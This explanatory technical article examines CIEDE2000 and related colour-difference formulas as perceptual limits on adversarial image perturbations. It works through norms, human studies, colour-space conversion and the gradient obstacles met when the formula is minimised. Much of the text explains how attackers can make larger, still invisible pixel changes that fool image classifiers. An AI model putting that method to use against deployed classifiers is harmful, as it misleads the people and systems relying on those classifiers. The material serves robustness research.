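# Colour-Difference Formulas as Limits on Adversarial Image Perturbations

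## Why small RGB changes are a poor measure of what people see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it, although a person would still label it correctly. An attacker usually alters a photograph faintly, by changing the colour values of many pixels by small amounts. The difference between the altered image and the original is called the perturbation. Researchers discovered the effect in deep neural networks in 2013. In *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) reported more than 3,000 papers on attacks and defences since their previous survey, which covered work up to 2018.

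Most adversarial attacks on images need a rule for how large a perturbation can get before people notice it. The usual rule adds up changes in the raw red, green and blue (RGB) values. A smaller number of papers instead use CIEDE2000, a formula from the International Commission on Illumination that estimates how different two colours look to a person. Manufacturers use it to check displays and printed materials. People are more sensitive to some colour changes than to others, so an attacker who uses such a formula might be able to change the RGB values much more without anyone noticing.

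### Classifiers and the attacks on them

An image classifier maps numbers to a label. It receives a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels as 268,203 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. The network computes a score for each label, called a logit, and assigns the label with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one and that people treat as probabilities. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. To change the label, an attacker has to make some wrong label's logit higher than the correct label's.

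In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker has complete access to the network, including all its parameters. The attacker can therefore compute gradients, which show how much each logit would rise or fall if any one of the image's 268,203 numbers changed slightly, and use them to improve the image step by step instead of guessing. Carlini and Wagner defend this strong assumption by arguing that an attacker who can only query a model can train a substitute, attack it, and use the resulting images against the original. This works because adversarial images made for one classifier tend to fool others, a property called transferability.

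A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label, such as "rifle" for an image of a turtle, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. Targeted attacks are harder, and their difficulty depends on the target, so Carlini and Wagner report results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest.

### Measuring a change in RGB numbers

Write the perturbation as a list of changes δ, one entry per colour value. Its Lp norm is

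$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The L2 and L-infinity norms matter most here. L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L-infinity is the largest single change, and is the limit of the formula as p grows. The literature also uses L0, the number of pixels that differ.

The L2 and L-infinity norms of a change in RGB values do not depend on which channel changed or what colour the pixel had. Suppose an attacker alters a three-pixel image, whose nine values each lie between 0 and 255, by raising the first pixel's blue value by 6, lowering the second's green value by 3 and raising the third's red value by 2. The L2 norm of this change is √(36 + 9 + 4) = 7 and the L-infinity norm is 6. Raising all nine values by 3 instead gives an L2 norm of √(9 × 9) = 9 and an L-infinity norm of 3, so the first change is smaller by L2 and the second by L-infinity. If the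 attacker had raised the first pixel's green value by 6 instead of its blue value, neither norm would change, even though *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2019) shows a green patch on which noise is visible in the green channel but invisible in the blue.

Perturbation sizes can be confusing because papers report them on two scales. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but most attack code first divides by 255, so that values run from 0 to 1. On the 0-to-1 scale, the first perturbation above has an L2 norm of about 0.027 and an L-infinity norm of about 0.024. Carlini and Wagner report all their sizes on this scale. Zhao and colleagues mix the two scales, giving an average L2 of 0.92 and an average L-infinity of 8.45 for one run of the Carlini-Wagner attack. On a single scale,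 L2 cannot be smaller than L-infinity, because the largest change is one of the terms in the L2 sum. Their L2 must therefore be on the 0-to-1 scale and their L-infinity on the 0-to-255 scale, which makes 8.45 equivalent to 0.033 on the 0-to-1 scale.

L2 also grows with image size. Shifting every RGB value in a 299-by-299 photograph by one level out of 255 gives an L2 norm of about 2.03, while the same shift in a 32-by-32 thumbnail gives 0.22.

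### Two ways to pose the problem

Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, separate two formulations that are easy to run together. Let *x* be the image, *y* its correct label and *D* any measure of distance between images. One formulation fixes a limit ε and asks for any perturbation that stays within it:

find δ such that the classifier's label for *x* + δ is not *y*, and *D*(*x* + δ, *x*) ≤ ε.

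The other sets no limit and asks for the smallest perturbation that works:

minimise *D*(*x* + δ, *x*) such that the classifier's label for *x* + δ is not *y*.

The minimisation and the limited version both require *x* + δ to be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. Solving the minimisation means solving the limited version for every ε at once, so it is more general and harder. An attacker can get from the limited version to the minimisation by brute force, running a limited attack repeatedly with a rising limit. Zhao and colleagues do this with I-FGSM, which keeps every change under an L-infinity limit.

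How to read an attack's results depends on whether it works within a fixed limit or looks for the smallest change that succeeds. Under a fixed limit, attacks differ in how often they succeed. Attacks that look for the smallest change almost always succeed on an undefended classifier, so they differ in the size of the change they needed. Most attacks that use colour difference are of this second kind, so their main results are sizes, which are only as meaningful as the distance measure *D*.

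### How a norm came to stand in for the eye

*D* was supposed to measure what a person would notice. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) notes that nobody can compute this efficiently, so every attack needs an approximation. Norms were the obvious choice because, as Goodfellow explains in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), they are easy to implement and to study mathematically. Another argument for L-infinity was that an 8-bit image already discards differences smaller than one level in 255, so a classifier should not react to changes below the precision of its input. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls the choice of L-infinity "reasonable but arbitrary", since what people notice depends on how many pixels change as well as on the largest change.

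Carlini and Wagner relied on earlier work for the view that Lp norms approximate human perception reasonably well. They acknowledged that no metric does so perfectly and left it to others to build a better one. They used Lp norms anyway so that they could compare their results with those of the attacks and defences they wanted to beat, which had also used these norms. That is a sound reason for one paper but a poor one for a whole field, yet the practice continued. In 2021, *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* described Lp norms as the academic community's de facto standard.

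### Neither necessary nor sufficient

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) challenge the assumption that a small norm means two images look alike. They distinguish whether a small norm is *necessary* for similarity, meaning that every image that looks like the original lies within the limit, from whether it is *sufficient*, meaning that every image within the limit looks like the original.

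Two images can look alike to a person without having similar RGB values, as examples from earlier research show. Slightly rotating or shifting a 32-by-32 picture of a dog changes nearly every number in the file and changes the classifier's label to cat, but a person still sees the same dog. For two such images, Sharif and colleagues report an L2 distance of at least 15.83, out of a maximum of 55.43, and an L-infinity distance of at least 0.87, out of a maximum of 1. Attacks confined to a small norm never find these images, and defences built for a small norm fail against them.

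To test sufficiency, they ran three online studies with 399 people in the United States. Each participant saw 25 images and picked the best of ten labels for each. One group saw unaltered images. Another saw images altered to fool only the classifier. A third group saw images altered by a similar amount, as measured by the norm, but to fool people too. For the L0 study, a team member made these by hand, retouching digits in a photo editor while watching the classifier's output. For the L2 and L-infinity studies, an algorithm steered the perturbation towards low structural similarity (SSIM), a standard score that compares the local structure of two images.

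| Norm and images | Size of change | Correct on originals | Correct when altered to fool the classifier | Correct when altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, handwritten digits | under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, small colour photos | 6 (0-to-1 scale) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, small colour photos | 0.1 (0-to-1 scale) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The 3% figure is striking, but digits are an easy case because a few well-placed pixels can turn one numeral into another. The photographs are better evidence. At the same L2 distance of 6, people's accuracy was 89% or 57% depending on where the change was made, so the norm alone did not determine what they saw. Goodfellow similarly found that under L0, L1 (the sum of absolute changes) and L2, an image of a different digit can be closer to the original than a noisy copy of the same digit.

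How far this criticism applies depends on the size of the limit. Sharif and colleagues found no published bound for an invisible L2 change and settled on 6 by trial, which is a root-mean-square change of about 28 levels out of 255 across a 32-by-32 colour image. The Carlini-Wagner perturbations that Zhao and colleagues measured had an L2 of 0.92 on much larger images, or less than half a level. A small enough L2 limit probably does guarantee that nobody notices the change. Sharif and colleagues concede that lower thresholds might be sufficient, though some attacks would then find no adversarial image. They also say that their results do not show that the changes in published adversarial images are visible. They tested whether people could still name the object, which can be possible even when the change is easy to see, and not whether people could see a change.

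So the sufficiency half matters mainly where perturbations are large. An attacker has more to gain from the necessity half, because if invisible changes exist outside the small-norm region, a better measure might find them. A colour formula doesn't help with the rotated dog, however. Applied pixel by pixel, it compares each point with whatever is now at the same position, so it would score the rotation as a large change, just as L2 does. It might fix a narrower fault, which is that RGB norms give equal weight to colour changes even when some are much easier to see than others.

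Replacing the norm does not guarantee a better measure. Sharif and colleagues found the same two faults in SSIM, which gives identical images a score of 1. An image of a horse and a slightly transformed copy scored only 0.36. Pictures of two different animals scored 0.89, while one of those pictures and a noisy version of it scored 0.77. They asked researchers to test any new measure on people. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) used human judgments within the search for adversarial examples. Norm-based work has continued, and *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) cites the Sharif paper.

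### What a colour measure is supposed to buy

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), best known for a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from most angles, had already moved away from RGB. It penalised perturbations by their L2 distance in CIELAB, a colour space from 1976 in which equal distances look roughly equal. This straight-line distance is itself a colour-difference formula, introduced with the space. Athalye and colleagues used it for convenience and did not study it or use a later, refined formula such as CIEDE2000. They acknowledge that some of their perturbations were noticeable.

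Zhao and colleagues studied the colour measure itself. They hypothesised that an attack that minimises a colour difference fitted to human judgments can make larger RGB changes without becoming more visible, and that these larger changes make the attack stronger. Any of the claims in this hypothesis could be false even if the others are true.

The claim that RGB size rises is the easiest to check, since it only takes computing the L2 and L-infinity norms of the finished perturbations. It is also the least interesting alone, because anyone can make a perturbation bigger.

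Evidence that visibility does not rise has to come from people. An attack that minimises CIEDE2000 will score well on CIEDE2000, so a low score shows that the optimiser worked, but it doesn't show whether observers agree. Zhao and colleagues do not claim that colour-based perturbations will always be dramatically less visible. They expect little difference where perturbations are already small. They expect the gain mostly in high-confidence attacks, which need larger changes because they continue until the wrong label's logit exceeds all the others by a set margin.

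The claim that the attack gets stronger has to be tested under conditions the attacker did not optimise for, such as after JPEG compression or on a different classifier. Success against the attacked classifier cannot show added strength, because a white-box attack with enough steps nearly always succeeds. Requiring two attacks to reach the same margin does not separate them either, since both will have reached it.

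## How CIEDE2000 scores the difference between two colours

CIEDE2000 gives each pair of colours a single score, written ΔE₀₀. Its inputs are CIELAB coordinates, so RGB pixels need to be converted first. This conversion removes some of the distortion in RGB distances before CIEDE2000 applies its own corrections.

### From RGB values to CIELAB

The same RGB numbers can produce different colours on different screens, so the conversion has to assume a particular RGB standard. Rony and colleagues note that image datasets do not record how the pictures were captured, so they assume sRGB, the common standard for screens and the web, and D65, a standard daylight white.

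The numbers in an sRGB file are not proportional to the amount of light. The format spends many of its 256 levels on dark tones, where people notice small steps. To recover the light, divide each stored value by 255 to get *c*, and then compute

$$c_{\text{lin}} = \begin{cases} c/12.92 & \text{if } c \le 0.04045 \\ \left(\dfrac{c+0.055}{1.055}\right)^{2.4} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A stored value of 15 becomes 0.0048 and 30 becomes 0.0130, while 240 becomes 0.871 and 255 becomes 1. Going from 240 to 255 therefore adds nearly sixteen times as much light as going from 15 to 30.

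The next stage mixes the three linear values into X, Y and Z, the coordinates that the International Commission on Illumination (CIE) introduced in 1931:

$$\begin{aligned} X &= 0.4124\,R + 0.3576\,G + 0.1805\,B \\ Y &= 0.2126\,R + 0.7152\,G + 0.0722\,B \\ Z &= 0.0193\,R + 0.1192\,G + 0.9505\,B \end{aligned}$$

Two colours with the same X, Y and Z look the same to an average observer under the same viewing conditions. Y is the luminance, or physical brightness. Green light supplies about 72% of the luminance of white and blue light about 7%, which is one reason noise in the green channel is easier to see.

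XYZ tells us whether two colours match, but distances in it are a poor guide to how different two colours look. CIE's *Colorimetry-Part 6* (2014), an edition of the CIEDE2000 standard, gives this as the reason for creating more uniform spaces. According to Luo (2002), in *Development of colour-difference formulae*, equally visible differences could differ by a factor of ten in length on the 1931 colour chart. CIELAB reduces this problem by taking cube roots, which compress bright values more than dark ones:

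$$L^* = 116\,f(Y/Y_n) - 16$$
$$a^* = 500\,[f(X/X_n) - f(Y/Y_n)]$$
$$b^* = 200\,[f(Y/Y_n) - f(Z/Z_n)]$$

Here *f*(*t*) is the cube root of *t* when *t* is above 0.008856, and 7.787*t* + 16/116 for darker values. X<sub>n</sub>, Y<sub>n</sub> and Z<sub>n</sub> are the coordinates of white, which are 0.9505, 1 and 1.0890 with the mixing weights above.

L* is lightness and runs from 0 for black to 100 for white. Positive a* means reddish and negative a* greenish, while positive b* means yellowish and negative b* bluish. Greys have a* and b* of zero. A colour's distance from that point in the a*b* plane is its chroma, C* = √(a*² + b*²), and its direction is its hue angle.

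### The 1976 difference and what it gets wrong

The 1976 difference is the straight-line distance in CIELAB:

$$\Delta E^*_{ab} = \sqrt{(\Delta L^*)^2 + (\Delta a^*)^2 + (\Delta b^*)^2}.$$

The same distance can be written as √(ΔL*² + ΔC*² + ΔH*²), where the terms are the differences in lightness, chroma and hue. ΔH* is a length rather than an angle because a one-degree change in hue moves a vivid colour further across the a*–b* plane than it moves a greyish one.

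Researchers can test this distance by choosing a base colour and finding the surrounding colours that look equally different from it. Plotted on the a*–b* plane, those colours form a closed curve around the base. If CIELAB were perceptually uniform, every curve would be a circle of the same size. Luo plots two large sets of such results, from the University of Bradford and from the Rochester Institute of Technology with DuPont, and both show ellipses of very different sizes, which are very small around greys and grow with chroma. People therefore tolerate a much larger CIELAB distance between two vivid reds than between two greys, so the 1976 formula exaggerates differences between vivid colours.

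This exaggeration is large. CMC, a formula the British textile trade developed in 1984, divides chroma differences by a weight that rises from 0.638 at grey to 3.4 at a chroma of 100. Chroma differences that are equal under CMC can therefore vary by up to 500% under the 1976 formula.

In most of the plane, the long axis of each ellipse points towards grey, so a change in chroma is harder to see than a change in hue of the same size. In the blue region, however, the ellipses tilt away from that direction. Luo reports that seven separate studies found a similar tilt, so it is very unlikely to be an accident of one laboratory's method.

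### The formula and its five corrections

CIEDE2000 keeps CIELAB and adjusts how much each kind of difference counts. It starts by stretching the red-green axis for colours near grey. Let C̄* be the average chroma of the two colours. Then

$$G = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \sqrt{\frac{\bar C^{*7}}{\bar C^{*7} + 25^7}}\right), \qquad a' = (1+G)\,a^*.$$

Recompute each colour's chroma C′ and hue angle h′ from a′ and b*, and leave lightness as it was. The differences between colour 1 and colour 2 are

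$$\Delta L' = L^*_2 - L^*_1, \quad \Delta C' = C'_2 - C'_1, \quad \Delta H' = 2\sqrt{C'_1 C'_2}\,\sin(\Delta h'/2),$$

where Δh′ is the hue angle from colour 1 to colour 2, taken the short way round the circle. The score is

$$\Delta E_{00} = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\Delta L'}{k_L S_L}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta C'}{k_C S_C}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta H'}{k_H S_H}\right)^2 + R_T\,\frac{\Delta C'}{k_C S_C}\,\frac{\Delta H'}{k_H S_H}}.$$

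The weights depend on the averages of the two colours, which a bar marks:

$$S_L = 1 + \frac{0.015(\bar L' - 50)^2}{\sqrt{20 + (\bar L' - 50)^2}}, \quad S_C = 1 + 0.045\,\bar C', \quad S_H = 1 + 0.015\,\bar C'\,T$$

$$T = 1 - 0.17\cos(\bar h' - 30^\circ) + 0.24\cos(2\bar h') + 0.32\cos(3\bar h' + 6^\circ) - 0.20\cos(4\bar h' - 63^\circ)$$

$$R_T = -2\sqrt{\frac{\bar C'^7}{\bar C'^7 + 25^7}}\;\sin\!\left(60^\circ \exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{\bar h' - 275^\circ}{25^\circ}\right)^2\right]\right)$$

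The factors k<sub>L</sub>, k<sub>C</sub> and k<sub>H</sub> allow for viewing conditions. They are usually 1, though the textile industry sets k<sub>L</sub> to 2 in the formula's predecessor, CIE94. The average hue needs care when the two angles lie on either side of zero. Sharma, Wu and Dalal (2005), in *The CIEDE2000 Color-Difference Formula*, found that most of the implementations then on the internet computed this average wrongly. They also found that the formula itself has small jumps, which matter for an attack that follows its gradient.

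Of the changes CIEDE2000 makes to the 1976 distance, the chroma weight S<sub>C</sub> has the largest effect. It is 1 for a grey, 3.25 at a chroma of 50 and 5.5 at a chroma of 100. The formula divides the chroma difference by this weight, so a change in vividness that scores 5.5 near grey scores only about 1 at a chroma of 100.

The hue weight S<sub>H</sub> also rises with chroma, but more slowly and at a rate that depends on the hue through the factor T. In the test colours that Sharma and colleagues published, T ranges from 0.36 for a dark violet-blue to 1.45 for a pinkish red. A shift in hue therefore adds more to the score in some vivid colours than in others.

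The lightness weight S<sub>L</sub> equals 1 at a lightness of 50 and rises to about 1.75 at black and at white, so lightness differences count most between mid-tones. Luo suggests that the minimum could reflect a crispening effect, in which a difference looks larger when both colours are close to the background behind them. If so, the weight holds only for samples on a mid-grey background. Luo also acknowledges that older experiments pointed to a different curve, and calls the disagreement a mystery. Melgosa, Cui and colleagues (2018) called this weight the most controversial of the five corrections and re-examined it with 13 datasets containing 7,420 colour pairs.

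The interaction term R<sub>T</sub> accounts for the tilt of the blue ellipses. It is close to zero except for vivid blues with hue angles near 275°, where it is negative. When a blue becomes more vivid, the term lowers the score if the hue also shifts towards purple and raises it if the hue shifts the other way. The first test pair from Sharma and colleagues is two vivid blues about 4 units apart in CIELAB, and its ΔE₀₀ is 2.04. Without the term the score would be 1.61, and with the term's sign reversed it would be 1.00.

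The last correction stretches the a axis. For colours very close to grey, G is almost 0.5, so differences in redness or greenness count almost 50% more. The stretch falls as chroma rises, to about 15% at a chroma of 25 and almost zero at 80.

CMC and CIE94 contain only the weights for lightness, chroma and hue. They differ most from CIEDE2000 in the blue and near-grey regions. CIEDE2000 also uses the averages of the two colours throughout, so, unlike with CMC, swapping the original and altered pixels does not change the score.

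### The human judgments behind the weights

The numbers in these weights come from fitting the formula to experiments in which people looked at pairs of physical samples, such as painted panels and dyed textiles. In one method, observers said whether the difference within a pair was larger or smaller than the difference within a fixed reference pair. In another, they matched the difference to one on a scale of grey samples. The committee that built CIEDE2000 wanted judgments of how different colours look, so it left out data on whether buyers would accept a colour match, which also depends on production costs and customers' opinions.

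Luo, who helped develop CIEDE2000, lists the four datasets and how well each formula fits them. His measure of misfit is roughly an average percentage error, so 0 means perfect agreement with the observers.

| Dataset | Colour pairs | Misfit of the 1976 formula | Misfit of CIEDE2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIT–DuPont | 156 | 22.1 | 19.0 |
| Witt | 418 | 70.3 | 38.4 |
| Kim and Nobbs | 307 | 46.7 | 23.1 |
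| Bradford (BFD) | 2,776 | 56.2 | 37.2 |
| All four, weighted | 3,657 | 56.3 | 32.6 |

Luo and Rigg compiled the Bradford set from earlier experiments on various materials, then ran a new experiment with more than 500 pairs of wool samples to put the older results on a common scale. The Kim and Nobbs pairs and the RIT–DuPont pairs were samples of glossy acrylic paint.

Among the six formulas Luo compares, CIEDE2000 fits best or second best on every data set. Some advantage was certain, because the committee tuned it on the same data. Two other facts are better evidence for the formula. It fits better than the formula Kim and Nobbs had fitted partly to their own colour pairs, and the committee kept a correction only after checking whether different studies supported it and whether it improved the fit significantly.

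CIEDE2000 still misses the combined data by about 33%. That is more than the error in the observers' judgments, which Luo puts at no more than about 10% for careful judgments by 20 or more observers, though other estimates are as high as 28%. A typical pair of colours that scores 1 might look to observers as if it should score 0.7 or 1.3. If an attack lowers the score by only a few percent, that reduction is therefore much smaller than the formula's own error.

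These datasets also limit the formula's range. Their average colour differences are below 5 CIELAB units, and nearly all of the samples reflected light rather than emitting it. BSI's *Colorimetry. CIEDE2000 colour-difference formula* covers displays only where they simulate reflecting or transmitting objects.

### Three changes of fifteen levels

Zhao and colleagues use a vivid green patch of 20 by 20 pixels, each with the RGB value (15, 240, 15). They add the same random noise, ranging from −15 to 15 levels, to the green channel in one copy and to the blue channel in another. The noise is visible in the green channel but not in the blue.

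Raising a single channel by 15, the top of that range, shows how CIEDE2000 separates the two copies. A third case makes the same change to the blue channel of a mid-grey, (128, 128, 128). These are the coordinates of the five colours involved:

| RGB | X | Y | Z | L* | a* | b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (15, 240, 15) | 0.3144 | 0.6246 | 0.1085 | 83.16 | −81.59 | 78.24 |
| (15, 255, 15) | 0.3604 | 0.7166 | 0.1238 | 87.80 | −85.52 | 82.08 |
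| (15, 240, 30) | 0.3159 | 0.6252 | 0.1163 | 83.19 | −81.18 | 76.12 |
| (128, 128, 128) | 0.2052 | 0.2159 | 0.2351 | 53.59 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| (128, 128, 143) | 0.2158 | 0.2201 | 0.2910 | 54.04 | 3.13 | −8.06 |

Take the extra green first. Lightness rises by 4.65 and chroma by 5.49, while the hue barely moves (ΔH′ is −0.05). The average lightness is 85.5, which gives a lightness weight of 1.53, and the average chroma is 115.8, which gives a chroma weight of 6.21. Dividing leaves 3.04 for lightness and 0.88 for chroma. With a hue of about 136° the interaction term is zero, so

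$$\Delta E_{00} = \sqrt{3.04^2 + 0.88^2 + 0.01^2} \approx 3.17.$$

The extra blue leaves lightness almost unchanged, at +0.03. Chroma falls by 1.75 and the hue difference is 1.26. The chroma weight is 6.05 and the hue weight 3.27, which reduce these to 0.29 and 0.38. The score is

$$\Delta E_{00} = \sqrt{0.02^2 + 0.29^2 + 0.38^2} \approx 0.48.$$

On the grey, the same blue step moves a* to 3.13 and b* to −8.06. The stretch of the a axis is nearly at its maximum here, so a′ becomes 4.70 and the chroma rises from 0 to 9.33. A perfect grey has no hue, so the hue difference is zero. The average chroma is only 4.66, which gives a chroma weight of 1.21, and the chroma term comes to 7.71. Lightness adds 0.44, and the score is

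$$\Delta E_{00} = \sqrt{0.44^2 + 7.71^2} \approx 7.72.$$

| Change | RGB distance | 1976 difference | CIEDE2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +15 green on vivid green | 15 | 7.19 | 3.17 |
| +15 blue on vivid green | 15 | 2.16 | 0.48 |
| +15 blue on mid-grey | 15 | 8.66 | 7.72 |

The blue step scores 16 times as much on grey as on vivid green. CIELAB alone accounts for a factor of 4, partly because of the sRGB curve, on which raising blue from 15 to 30 adds much less light than raising it from 128 to 143. The other factor of 4 comes from CIEDE2000's weights, mostly the chroma weight. An attack that used the simpler 1976 distance would therefore already have some of the freedom that CIEDE2000 allows.

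An attacker could raise the blue channel of the vivid green by about 26 levels before ΔE₀₀ reached 1. On the mid-grey, raising it by one level gives a ΔE₀₀ of about 0.6, and by two levels about 1.2. An attacker therefore has almost no room to change colours near grey, and little to exploit in an image made up of grey walls, fog or concrete.

Even in vivid colours, CIEDE2000 leaves more room to change chroma and hue than lightness. Nearly all of the 3.17 for the green step comes from lightness, because the formula divides lightness differences by at most about 1.75 but can divide chroma differences by more than 6. An attack guided by CIEDE2000 should therefore favour changes to the chroma and hue of vivid colours over changes to their lightness. In the green patch, this means changing the blue channel rather than the green one.

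### Where the threshold of 1 comes from

Papers on adversarial images usually interpret the scores as Rony and colleagues do. A difference below 1 is imperceptible, one between 1 and 2 is visible on close examination, and one between 2 and 10 is visible at a glance. Above 10, the colours count as different. By this scale, the blue noise on the green patch is invisible and the green noise is obvious, which agrees with what Zhao and colleagues saw.

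That agreement is encouraging, but the scale has no clear experimental source. Rony and colleagues cite none, and the paper they cite for the formula, by Sharma and colleagues, states that it does not address how well the formula matches human perception. The closest match to the scale is a table in *Delta E 101*, an online guide, with nearly the same bands. The guide gives a single table for "Delta E" before introducing the 1976, 1994 and 2000 formulas, but one table cannot be right for all three. The blue step on vivid green scores 2.16 under the 1976 formula, which is in the table's range for differences visible at a glance, and 0.48 under CIEDE2000, which is in its range for invisible differences.

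Industry pages disagree about the cut-off too. The Pantone help page *What does Delta E (ΔE or dE) signify* gives the same bands up to 10 as a rule of thumb. Pantone warns that a difference of 1 can be plainly visible in neutral colours and prefers CIEDE2000 for that reason. Datacolor, which sells colour-measuring instruments, calls differences up to 0.2 unnoticeable and those from 0.2 to 1.0 noticeable. Its page discusses Delta E values in printing generally, so it does not establish the limit for CIEDE2000.

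The data used to fit CIEDE2000 do not establish 1 as the threshold of visibility either. In the RIT–DuPont experiments, observers compared pairs of colours with a near-grey reference pair 1 CIELAB unit apart, to determine which differences looked as large as the reference. Observers had to see the reference difference to make this comparison, so a difference of about 1 near grey was probably visible in those conditions. Finding a just-noticeable difference requires another kind of experiment, which measures the smallest change that observers detect at a stated rate, such as half the time, under stated viewing conditions.

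A score of 1 is best read as a small difference near the limit of what people can see, and some people may notice differences that score lower. The score applies to two uniform samples side by side, whereas in a photograph the texture and neighbouring pixels also affect what people notice.

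## Turning the formula into a quantity that can be minimised

CIEDE2000 scores one pair of colours, but altering a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels creates 89,401 pairs of original and altered pixels. An attack must combine the scores for all pairs into a single number and compute its gradient. Combining the scores is easy. It is harder to get reliable gradients from a formula that the colour industry built for measurement, and the first attack code to attempt this contained errors.

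### One score for a whole image

Zhao and colleagues compute ΔE₀₀ at every pixel and take the L2 norm of the results. This gives the accumulated colour difference:

$$C_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \big(\Delta E_{00,i}\big)^2},$$

where *i* runs over the pixels. Like any L2 norm, C2 grows with the size of the image, so values for images of different sizes are not directly comparable. Dividing it by the square root of the number of pixels gives the root-mean-square difference per pixel, and for a 299-by-299 image that means dividing by 299. In targeted attacks with 1,000 steps, PerC-AL, the faster of their two attacks, reached an average C2 of 57.1, or about 0.19 per pixel.

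An average of 0.19 sounds safely invisible, but very different perturbations can have the same C2:

| Where the change is | Pixels changed | ΔE₀₀ at each changed pixel | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 89,401 | 0.2 | 59.8 |
| One 100 by 100 block | 10,000 | 0.6 | 60 |
| One 10 by 10 patch | 100 | 6 | 60 |
| One pixel | 1 | 60 | 60 |

On the customary scale, a difference of 0.2 is imperceptible and a difference of 6 is visible at a glance. The patch covers about 0.1% of the image, so a viewer could miss it, but anyone looking at that spot would probably see it. C2 also ignores position, so scattering the patch's 100 pixels across the photograph would not change the score.

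Squaring the differences discourages concentrated changes. The slope of C2 with respect to one pixel's difference is that difference divided by C2, so a small reduction at a pixel with a difference of 6 lowers C2 thirty times as much as the same reduction at a pixel with a difference of 0.2. An attack that minimises C2 can still leave a conspicuous patch if fooling the classifier by changing other pixels would raise C2 more. Zhao and colleagues report C2 averaged over all the images on which an attack succeeded, which can also hide a few badly altered photographs. Reporting the largest ΔE₀₀ in each image, or a high percentile, would reveal both problems.

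### What gradient descent needs, and where CIEDE2000 obstructs it

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the perturbation a short step in the direction in which the score falls fastest. To work well, it needs the score to have a slope at every point the descent reaches, and that slope should change gradually. Software calculates the slope with the chain rule, working backwards from C2 through ΔE₀₀, CIELAB, XYZ and linear light to the stored RGB values and multiplying the slopes of the separate stages. If any stage has an infinite or undefined slope, the product is unusable.

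The first obstacle is that CIEDE2000 has no gradient at the original image, where every difference is zero. The formula takes the square root of a sum *S*, so ΔE₀₀ = √*S*. The slope of the root is 1/(2√*S*), which is infinite when *S* is zero, while the slope of *S* is zero there. The software multiplies infinity by zero and returns "not a number". Near this point the score is shaped like a cone standing on its tip, where it has no single slope.

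This problem recurs after an attack leaves the original image. If a step pushes a white pixel above 255, clipping returns it to 255 and the pixel is again identical to the original. PerC-AL divides the colour gradient by its norm over the whole image, so one undefined entry would make the entire step undefined. Minimising the square of C2 avoids the root only if the code sums the values of *S* directly, because code that takes the root and then squares it still has to differentiate the root.

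Greys cause a second problem because they have no hue. Sharma and colleagues set the hue of a grey to zero and use the other colour's hue as the average. Pairs 7 and 8 of their test data compare a grey with a faint yellow-green in both orders, and a correct implementation gives 2.3669 for each. This convention settles the value of the formula but not its slope. At a chroma of 0.01, moving a colour by another 0.01 at right angles to its hue direction turns its hue by 45°. The effect on the score is tiny, because the formula multiplies the hue difference by the square root of the product of the two chromas, but to compute the slope the software again has to multiply a huge number by a tiny one. Chroma is also a square root and has the same kind of tip at grey.

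Rounding can hide this case. Rony and colleagues use 95.0489 and 108.8840 as the X and Z coordinates of white, on a scale where Y is 100. With the usual four-digit mixing weights, a white pixel then gets a b* of about −0.01 instead of 0, so rounding alone gives it a bluish hue. Code that detects greys by testing whether a* and b* are exactly zero will miss most of them, though it will still catch pure black.

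The third obstacle is that the formula has jumps. CIEDE2000 averages the two hues by taking the direction halfway between them, the short way round the circle. When the hues are almost opposite, a tiny change can reverse which way is shorter, and the average then changes by 180°. In pair 10 of the test data, the two colours have a* values of 2.49 and −2.49, and b* values of −0.0010 and 0.0010. Pair 11 is the same except that the last value is 0.0011. The average hue goes from 270° to 90°, the factor T in the hue weight falls from 0.72 to 0.62, and ΔE₀₀ rises from 7.1792 to 7.2195. A jump can also lower ΔE₀₀, which falls from 4.8045 to 4.7461 between pairs 14 and 15.

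Sharma and colleagues found that the largest of these jumps is 0.2734 for colours within 5 CIELAB units of each other and 0.0119 for colours within 1 unit. They also found two smaller jumps. One occurs when the hues are opposite, because the sign of the hue difference flips there. The flip affects the formula only through the interaction term, which it changed by at most 0.031 in the cases they plotted. The other occurs because the interaction term treats 0° and 360° as different angles, and it is small enough to ignore.

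They concluded that the jumps rule out gradient-based optimisation, which needs both the function and its first derivative to be continuous. In their conference slides *Mathematical Discontinuities in CIEDE2000 Color Difference Computations*, Sharma, Wu and colleagues call this a serious limitation. They add that CIELAB has continuous first derivatives by design and that CMC and CIE94 kept this property.

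That conclusion is too strong for adversarial attacks. Jumps occur only when the original and altered colours lie on opposite sides of grey, and in most attacks the two colours are so close that the jump is around 0.01 or less. The gradient does not include the jump, so a step across it can slightly raise the score when it should lower it according to the gradient. This is acceptable because an attack keeps the best image found and does not need to prove that no better one exists. The jumps matter more for large perturbations of nearly grey pixels, and for any mathematical argument that assumes the formula is smooth.

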